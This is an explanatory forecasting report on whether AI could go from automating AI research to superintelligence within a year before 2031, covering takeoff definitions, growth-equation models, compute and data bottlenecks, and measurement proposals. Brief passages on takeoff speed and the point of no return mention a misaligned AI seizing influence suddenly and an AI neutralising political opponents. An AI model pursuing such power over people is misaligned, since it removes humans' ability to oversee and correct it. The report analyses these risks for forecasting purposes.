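# Forecasting a short AI takeoff within five years: definitions, evidence, and commitments to revise

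## What a short takeoff is and how forecasters define it

In forecasts about artificial intelligence, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People expect a takeoff because building AI is itself skilled mental work. AI systems that could do this work without people might build better systems, which would then do it better still. Proposed lengths for a takeoff range from minutes to centuries. The length matters because governments, companies and researchers would have only that long to react. In this report, a short takeoff, also called a fast takeoff, is one that lasts a year or less.

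### Arriving soon and moving fast

The speed of a takeoff is different from its date, though people often confuse the two. Forecasters use the word "timelines" for the date, so someone with short timelines expects a named milestone soon, whatever happens after it. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, which measures AI abilities, puts the boundary between timelines and takeoff at the moment AI takes over AI research completely. Timelines cover the period before that moment, and takeoff is the period from then until superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

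An AI takeoff can come early or late and, separately, be fast or slow, and people have described all four combinations. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, leans towards an early, fast takeoff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI will probably become able to run AI research without people in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

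Writing on Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra suspects that sceptics who worry little about AI commonly expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can) within a few years, but expect it to change the physical world very gradually. This is partly a matter of definition. People who forecast AGI within a year or two tend to mean something milder by the term, and a takeoff measured from a less capable system takes longer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case that early AGI followed by a slow takeoff might be the safest combination.

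The comments under *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* include a worked example of a late, fast takeoff. Suppose that superintelligence needs a training run of 10^34 arithmetic operations, which is many years off, and that the first AI able to transform the economy needs 3 × 10^33, a bit under a third as much. Both would then arrive late, but only about a year apart. An example of a late, slow takeoff comes from Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson finds it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without assuming that AGI would have taken at least 10^38 operations to train with 2020 algorithms, which also puts AGI itself a long way off.

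The arrival date and the takeoff speed may still be correlated, but the direction is uncertain. In the simulations behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), early arrivals tend to go with fast takeoffs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, doubts the link because vast amounts of computing power would already have accumulated by a late arrival date. According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, if the difficulty of building AGI is held fixed, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because the weaker systems before it help researchers less.

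The vocabulary adds to the difficulty because people use the same terms to mean different things. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term* describes its writer's long-held assumption that a "slow takeoff" takes more calendar time. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who popularised the phrase, meant something closer to smooth, and a smooth takeoff could well reach superintelligence sooner. One commenter there points out that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and recommends naming a start point, an end point and a duration instead. Timelines need similar precision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists half a dozen events that people may be dating when they give a timeline, including the arrival of a system with some particular ability, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change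 the outcome.

### What starts and stops the clock

The best-known definition of takeoff speed by elapsed time comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom measures the time from a roughly human-level system to strong superintelligence, which the book describes as "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of competing usages, lists Bostrom's bands as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months to years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. The bands reflect how much time institutions would have to act. Over decades, governments can respond and developers can test stronger systems step by step, but over days they can do neither. By this standard, most of what people now call a fast takeoff, including one that takes six months, is moderate.

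Critics have objected to both the unit and the endpoints used to measure takeoff. Some would replace clock time with the amount of work needed to make the systems safe, which is closer to what matters but much harder to measure. Tobias Baumann thinks AI will surpass people in some fields long before others, so no single moment would count as reaching "human level". He would track the share of economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems.

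An older argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson was about both the speed of takeoff and whether a single system would pull ahead. In Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", or "foom", one system quickly outstrips the rest of the world's ability to control it. Hanson expected progress to spread across many projects, so he is often placed on the slow side, although he also thought machine intelligence could make the economy double within months.

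Christiano's test is based on world output rather than levels of intelligence. A takeoff is slow if the world economy completes a doubling within four years before the first year in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year, well above any rate on record, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval. If output never doubles within a year, the catalogue lists this as "no takeoff". AI Impacts, a research group, applied the same rule to past growth, checking whether each doubling of world output followed an earlier one that took no more than four times as long. It found that exceptions probably occurred only before 3000 BC.

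Even a takeoff that counts as slow could feel abrupt. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI output is a perfect substitute for human output and triples every year. If human output is set at 1, world output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 0.01, so the total has already come very close to doubling, and ordinary human growth completes the four-year doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, yet two years before the one-year doubling began, AI made up only a tenth of the economy. A modestly higher growth rate would make the takeoff fast. If AI output quadruples each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is 0.5, and the total has grown by only about half over the preceding four years.

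Davidson's main measure starts its clock when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and stops it when AI could do the same for all of them. Nearly every word there has a technical meaning, which the full report spells out:

- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the brain does. It includes a plumber's working out what is wrong with a pipe.
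- The percentages weight each task by pay. A task's weight is the total that people earn while doing it, divided by the total that people earn.
- "Readily" means that the engineering and reorganisation would pay for itself, and would take less than a year if organisations made it a priority.
- "Automate" requires enough computing power to replace every worker at the task. An AI that writes emails perfectly has not automated email if the world can run only one copy.

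The forecast depends on which tasks are counted. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 25% chance of a takeoff lasting under a year when counting tasks across the whole economy, and about 10% when counting only AI research and development tasks. The estimates differ because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy. By the time AI could do 20% of the world's cognitive work, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research and speeding up its own improvement.

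Davidson's measure of takeoff ends at human-level AI. He estimates the time from AGI to superintelligence separately, and his best guess is less than a year unless people choose to go slower. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* summarises the forecast as about three years from 20% to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. So a forecaster can predict both a three-year takeoff by Davidson's measure and a fast transition from AGI to superintelligence.

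The AI Futures Project uses four successive milestones. It defines the first two by what an AI company would choose. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the later update by Lifland and colleagues define the milestones in plain language, and the 2025 model gives numerical tests.

- Automated Coder (AC): a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, the AI must match the whole human coding staff while using 5% of the company's computing power.
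- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The model adds a test of research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and at picking and interpreting experiments. The AI must do as well as a staff in which every researcher is as good as the top one.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.
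- Superintelligence: AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

To measure how far a superintelligence in this sense exceeds humans, the AI Futures Project uses standard deviations, the usual statistical measure of spread. If the best human in some field is four standard deviations above the median professional, a superintelligence must be eight above the best human, or twelve above the median. No human population has ever contained anyone near twelve, so that level is an extrapolation that nobody could check against a real person.

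### Abilities, effects and the shape of the curve

Christiano's test measures AI's effect on the world, while the AI Futures Project's milestones measure what AI can do. Davidson calls the first impact takeoff and the second capabilities takeoff, and expects impact takeoff to take longer. He guesses that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them, but that the economy will take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of tasks to using it in more than 95%, provided the AI does what its makers intend. New technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures. Workers and organisations that stand to lose will resist, and many people will hesitate to let machines make decisions.

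The effects of AI could also grow faster than its abilities. A company might use its best systems internally to improve the next ones, and release a superhuman system only when this process stops producing gains. A misaligned AI, one with aims its makers did not want, might have little influence for years and then seize a great deal at once. Cotra also prefers to measure impact, by counting how many years of progress at the old human pace fields such as batteries and robotics make in one calendar year.

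Kokotajlo has argued against using world output to define takeoff. He says people want the forecast so they know how long they have until the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the danger. AI would cause both output growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities, and each after its own delay. An AI good enough at politics to neutralise its opponents might exist years before there are enough new factories and robots to noticeably raise world output. Anyone who expects output growth and the point of no return to coincide has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar. He also offers a historical precedent, though he warns against relying on it too heavily. European powers already ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, well before world growth accelerated in the nineteenth century.

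Output has advantages as a measure. It can be measured without relying on AI companies' claims, and a doubling of the world economy is hard to hide. Davidson notes that output is correlated with military power and technological progress, and that AI would be the natural explanation if growth accelerated without another apparent cause. Comparing successive doubling times also avoids setting an arbitrary threshold for "human-level". But Davidson concedes that output lags behind ability and that physical bottlenecks can limit it. In his growth model, unlimited mental labour multiplies output only about fourfold if machinery and technology stay fixed. Output is a sensible measure of whether AI has transformed the world, but it is close to useless for tracking a transition that takes a year or less inside a few companies, because the annual figures would come out after the transition had ended.

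A takeoff can also be short without a sudden jump. Katja Grace of AI Impacts calls progress discontinuous when one advance pushes some measure well above the level expected from past progress, and she measures the jump by the years of ordinary progress it skipped. Continuous progress stays roughly on the expected curve, but that curve can be very steep. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away.

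Davidson's estimates illustrate how steep a continuous takeoff could be. He expects effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms, to grow more than fivefold a year once AI could do 20% of tasks, and possibly a hundredfold. If full automation needs only ten times as much effective compute as 20% automation, hundredfold annual growth would close the gap in six months. He draws that possibility from the threefold difference in brain size between chimpanzees and humans. His best guess is a ten-thousandfold gap, which would take nearly six years to close at fivefold annual growth. Neither path contains a jump, but whether a path counts as continuous also depends on the trend one starts from. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* remarks that an extrapolation from the eighteenth century would have missed the industrial revolution.

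### One history, several verdicts

In one hypothetical history, AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks in January 2027. A leading company reaches AC in January 2028 and SAR in January 2029. By April 2029 AI can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. It reaches TED-AI in July and becomes a superintelligence in October, and by March 2030 it exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. Benchmark scores climb steeply throughout but follow the curve that forecasters had predicted. Licensing rules and a shortage of machinery hold back the wider economy. World output doubles between January 2031 and January 2035, and first doubles within a single year in 2036.

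| Definition | Relevant dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's bands | April 2029 to March 2030, 11 months | Moderate |
| Christiano's output test | Four-year doubling complete by January 2035, one-year doubling in 2036 | Slow |
| From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | January 2027 to April 2029, 27 months | Longer than a year |
| AC to superintelligence | January 2028 to October 2029, 21 months | Longer than a year |
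| SAR to superintelligence | January 2029 to October 2029, 9 months | Short |
| Grace's discontinuity | No departure from trend | Continuous |

Two people who bet against each other in 2026 on whether there would be a "fast takeoff" could agree on the date of every one of these events and still both claim to have won. The row that comes out short also depends on when SAR is dated. If a more lenient judge had dated it to September 2028, the passage would have taken 13 months.

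### The working proposition

The rest of this report forecasts whether, before the end of 2031, AI will go from SAR to superintelligence in a year or less. The forecast needs a fixed statement like this so that it can be revised in light of evidence. Measuring from SAR isolates the disputed question of whether AI research speeds up once people no longer limit its pace.

The statement's probability is the chance that SAR arrives before the end of 2031, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, superintelligence follows within a year and before the deadline. One forecaster might put these at 90% and one third, and another at 40% and 75%. Both would give the statement a 30% probability, but news that SAR is close should raise the second forecaster's estimate much more than the first's.

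The proposition could be false even if the takeoff is short, because superintelligence could arrive after the deadline. This would happen if SAR came in August 2031 and superintelligence in February 2032. A pause in AI development could also make the proposition false. Many published forecasts leave out that possibility. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so their probabilities can't be applied to this proposition without adjustment.

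A deeper difficulty is who decides that SAR has arrived. The definition depends on whether a company would choose its AI researchers or the best human researchers working without AI, and no company is likely to make that choice. Only the company's own staff would know enough to guess the answer, and they might have reasons to announce SAR early to investors or late to regulators. There may also be no clear moment to announce, since Mowshowitz observes that self-improvement has no fixed starting time, even if people can usefully speak of a point at which it has clearly begun.

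Forecasters therefore track substitute measures, such as time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For the ECI, the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Neither measure has an established level that corresponds to SAR. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they do not know which time horizon corresponds even to AC, or whether any finite one does.

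SAR might also arrive without leading to TED-AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that evidence of AI automating AI research has no bearing on the step from SAR to TED-AI, the step that people with long timelines dispute. They think progress there will have to wait for things outside the research loop, such as data from fields other than AI research. The objection matters for the working proposition because superintelligence requires superiority at virtually all cognitive tasks, so an AI that excelled only at building AI would not qualify.

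A company could also reach SAR in 2030, keep the system for its own research, and have a superintelligence eight months later without telling anyone. The proposition would be true, but at the end of 2031 everyone outside the company might score it false. Forecasters who endorse the proposition have to say beforehand whether records that surface later can reopen the question, and who will interpret them.

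## What theory and models say about the speed of a takeoff

SAR is the point at which AI can replace a company's best human researchers. The time from SAR to superintelligence depends on a feedback loop in which AI does research that improves AI, and the improved AI does more research. Models of takeoff speed try to estimate how strong this loop is and what might weaken it. Because no company has completely automated its research yet, these models all extrapolate from a period in which people were still essential.

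### How the loop works

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into two steps. First, AI systems that become better, faster or cheaper at research have the same effect as a larger research staff. Second, that staff produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper focuses on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind an AI. A company can use improved software almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

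The automated staff could number in the millions. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (a token is a word or a fragment of one). In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's systems.

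Feedback loops are common in technology, and most don't lead to explosive growth. The technologist Ramez Naam made this sceptical argument in 2014. Intel used tens of thousands of people and huge numbers of processors to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones, and the result was steady progress. Naam argued that designing a smarter mind may get harder faster than the designer gets smarter. The usual answer is that people remained an essential part of Intel's loop, and they didn't get faster when the chips did. AI that replaces the researchers would speed up much more of the process. But this doesn't answer Naam's point about difficulty, which depends on how fast the design problem gets harder compared with how fast the designer improves.

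### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write A for the quality of AI software and E for the effective amount of research labour. They use an equation that economists developed to describe innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If it is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A fixed staff can keep software growing at a constant percentage rate if β is zero, but its percentage gains shrink over time if β is above zero.

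Under full automation, E depends on A. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, E doubles when A doubles. Developers could instead use the improvement to make each AI more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers would still rise in proportion to A, though they admit the assumption is questionable. Either way, E is proportional to A, so the equation becomes dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c is a constant. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β).

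Software's growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, which means that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1. When r equals 1, software improves at a steady percentage rate. When r is below 1, software still improves, but its growth rate keeps falling. When r exceeds 1, the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues take their numbers from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated the returns to research in three fields of AI for Epoch AI in 2025. Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so their ratio r is about 1.39 and their difference is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long.

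The first doubling in the example takes 4.5 months because software advances have recently halved the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about that often. Each later doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the one before, so growth becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add the doubling times, which gives 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

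The result is sensitive to the exponents. The table shows the sum for other exponents, always for nine doublings, which make software 512 times better.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 21 months |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% | 40 months |
| 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 116% | 6.5 years |
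| 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 146% | 23 years |

The second row keeps r the same but lowers λ to 1, because a λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill concede that this is unrealistic, and hope the data give a better estimate of the ratio r than of either exponent.

Every row in the table starts from today's pace of research, which leaves out any sudden gain from automation itself. Suppose that replacing a few thousand people with millions of AIs made research five times as fast overnight. All the times in the table would then be a fifth as long, and even with r at 0.79, nine doublings would take about 16 months. So r above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a short takeoff.

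Nobody knows how many doublings separate SAR from superintelligence either. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before it hits its limits, the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. Nine doublings would account for fewer than three of those orders of magnitude.

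### Diminishing returns

In fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that AI could be different because the feedback loop would supply the extra researchers. The value of r is meant to indicate whether the loop would supply them fast enough.

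Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide. The interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) both include values above and below 1, since one is 0.73 to 2.09 and the other is 0.38 to 2.71.

The underlying data are also weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers and software progress by a single average growth rate. Papers are a poor proxy for effort because ideas cross between fields. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a technique inspired by computer vision research, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind it. When Ho and Whitfill instead used OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025, their figures implied an r of about 0.96.

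Estimates of r have known biases in both directions. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some algorithms are much more useful in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the progress credited to software may therefore have depended on hardware, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would raise r. The evidence is consistent with an r of either 0.8 or 1.5, and the two lead to very different takeoffs.

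### Computing power for experiments

Millions of automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Economists analyse this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run, but if it is below 1, extra researchers achieve less and less without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with σ below 1, a software-driven explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

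Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that computing power easily substitutes for researchers. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at close to full scale became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power, they got a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

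Whitfill and Wu's data can't show which version is right. They had only 27 observations, and they relied on one news report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. The training figures therefore appear on both sides of their second equation, which weakens it as a test.

Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, where σ equals 1. Extra labour always helps, but computing power accounts for about two thirds of research effort. This cuts r by two thirds and puts all the central estimates below 1. Applying the same cut to Chan and colleagues' example lengthens 17 months to 23 years, as the last row of the table above shows.

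Those who expect an explosion reply that researchers can already predict how large models will behave from very small ones, and that automated researchers might get better at it. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that need the most computing power to find and validate.

A shortage of computing power might also take effect too late to prevent a short takeoff. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula with σ at about 0.83. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. But a company near that limit would still make as much progress in one year as it would in decades at today's pace. Ruling out a short takeoff would require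 a much lower limit, and therefore a lower σ or a larger role for computing power.

### Data and tasks that resist automation

AI has relied heavily on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues say the supply is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this problem by having models attempt tasks and learn from whether they succeeded. This method suits AI research because an agent can make a change, run a test and see the result. It works less well in biology, where laboratory results are slow and noisy.

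Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that companies already spend about 20% of their computing power on generating data. Davidson expects money to solve the data shortage, telling Transformer, "The market economy will find a way." Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, disagrees, because AI would need more data before it could master the research process. If Reed is right, the shortage would delay SAR and also slow the progress that follows it.

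Tasks that only people can do also limit the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity when computing power is unlimited but AI can do only a share α of the tasks. The ceiling is L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), where L is the number of human researchers and σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0.5, automating 90% of tasks raises capacity to at most 100 times that of the human staff. Automating 99% raises the limit to 10,000 times, so the last few tasks have a disproportionate effect on it.

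However, a company that has reached SAR by definition no longer needs its human researchers, so tasks that only humans can do should mostly affect when SAR arrives, not how fast progress is afterwards. Another imbalance could persist after SAR. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to improve some parts of model training much more than others. If training consists of two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them almost free, overall efficiency can only double. They call the result a growth spurt, an acceleration that stalls until AI can also improve the other process.

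### Training runs and the length of a generation

A frontier training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what such delays do to the growth equation. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases.)

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the 17-month example, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this literally, but the equation also misdescribes earlier growth. Real improvement comes in rounds, because each system helps to build its successor, which can't help until it exists.

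Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If it stays constant, growth can be faster than exponential but can never become infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. For infinite growth, generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years.

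Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can fall that far. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those gains would soon run out without changes to the model itself. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as machines replaced people, settle at a much faster steady rate once generation times stopped falling, and then level off.

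If each generation of models takes three months, a one-year takeoff has time for only four, and each has to cover about a quarter of the distance from SAR to superintelligence. Developers could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run. More efficient training would also shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

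Ord doesn't find any of this reassuring, because even if automation made research ten times as fast with no further acceleration, AI would still make a decade of progress every year.

### Limits to parallel work

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) identifies a different flaw in the growth equation. The equation implies that enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in any amount of time. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory trying to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test the improvements, probably several times over.

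Trammell's alternative model adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise the ceiling, and what happens after automation depends on how fast it rises:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard equation still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
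- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their work. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling considerably, but only once. AI could also speed up research by becoming smarter instead of more numerous, in which case the ceiling on numbers would matter less. Forecasters can't infer how fast the ceiling rises from the growth rates they use to estimate r, and hardly anyone has studied the question.

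### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would speed up even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. This depends on three quantities multiplied together:

- The return to research, which is the same as r. They put it at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
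- How much software improvements raise AI's abilities. Measuring ability on the ECI, they get a value of about 6.5.
- How much each extra ECI point adds to research effort, for which they found almost no direct evidence.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three factors exceeds 1. If the first two are 1 and 6.5, this requires each extra ECI point to add more than about 15% to research effort.

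To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If they had gained nothing from AI when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, the gain was about 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower because the engineers likely overestimated their gains. But the effect seems to have grown over this period, so the latest models may add more per point than the average.

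The conclusion that AI is still below the threshold depends on the assumption that software efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of 10-fold a year. Using that estimate, and leaving everything else unchanged, raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. The estimates are also less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Whitfill co-wrote three of the papers and Davidson is one of Chan's co-authors.

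Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers how newer evidence should change estimates of the loop's strength. The evidence is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has become roughly twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI. Davidson divides the loop into three stages:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did before. The amount of research labour, adjusted for quality, increased a great deal while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress.
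- **From more labour to more total research effort.** Davidson considers this stage slightly stronger. Progress sped up although the growth of training computing power didn't, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. It doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
- **From more research effort to better AI.** This stage looks a bit stronger, because some of the recent acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier.

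The largest change is at the stage that contributes most to bringing full automation closer. Davidson treats the evidence as a strong reason to expect automation sooner and a moderate reason to expect acceleration after it. He has become more cautious about that acceleration. In the first version of the post, six days earlier, he wrote that the twofold speed-up "rules out" strong bottleneck views.

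### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a simulation by the AI Futures Project that combines many of these ideas. Its inputs include projected growth in human staff and computing power, the trend in time horizons, and estimates of how quickly AI improves at coding and research taste. The simulation produces a range of possible dates for each milestone from AC to superintelligence, and therefore a range of takeoff lengths.

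The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI gradually automates coding until it reaches AC. In the second, it automates research taste until it reaches SAR. The third is the intelligence explosion. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. Progress can therefore continue even when computing power limits the number of experiments, as long as research taste keeps improving.

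The takeoff forecast therefore depends heavily on research taste, which is very hard to measure. In the simulation, taste grows by a factor of about 3.7 for every three standard deviations of human ability, so a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste. This extrapolates far beyond any real person, as does the group's definition of superintelligence.

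Assumptions about partial automation also affect the forecast. The model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because the group now expected less of a speed-up before that point.

### From AI research to everything else

All these models measure progress in AI research or software efficiency, so they don't resolve Tadepalli's objection that the step from SAR to TED-AI may have to wait for data from other fields.

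Cunningham and colleagues model the same possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into the loop. Software efficiency could therefore accelerate while broad capabilities did not, if each gain in efficiency improved broad capabilities less than the one before. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would be concentrated in work that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics.

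Ord reaches a similar conclusion by imagining an AI with unlimited computing power. With current designs and training methods, it still might not do well in fields where nobody has a clear way to score answers. An explosion in efficiency could therefore reach its limit and still leave AI worse than people at some kinds of work.

The strongest counterargument is that automated researchers could work on this problem too. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. The definition of SAR also counts against a very narrow reading of Tadepalli's objection, because it requires better research taste than the best human researchers have. Research taste is hard to score automatically, so such an AI would already have mastered at least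 one skill of the kind sceptics expect to lag.

But having one such skill doesn't mean having all of them. AI companies have decades of records of AI experiments to learn from, and a failed experiment uses up only computing time. Medicine, management and diplomacy offer nothing comparable. An AI might learn to learn these skills quickly, but no current measurement of AI research speed shows that it will. An estimate for the transition from SAR to superintelligence should therefore include a separate probability for this step, even if r is well above 1.

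### What would narrow the disagreement

The models differ mainly because they assume different values for quantities that companies or outside researchers could measure:

- **The growth of software efficiency.** Companies could publish the computing power behind each new model, which has been uncertain since 2024. Estimates of r depend directly on this figure.
- **The division of research spending** among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Companies publish almost nothing about the last of these. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.
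- **The research effort that each new model adds.** The 9% estimate relies on engineers' own impressions of their productivity.
- **The value of σ.** Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
- **Generation time.** Ord proposes that governments require leading companies to report it, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows.
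- **The number of AI agents that can usefully work on one problem,** and how quickly better coordination raises it.
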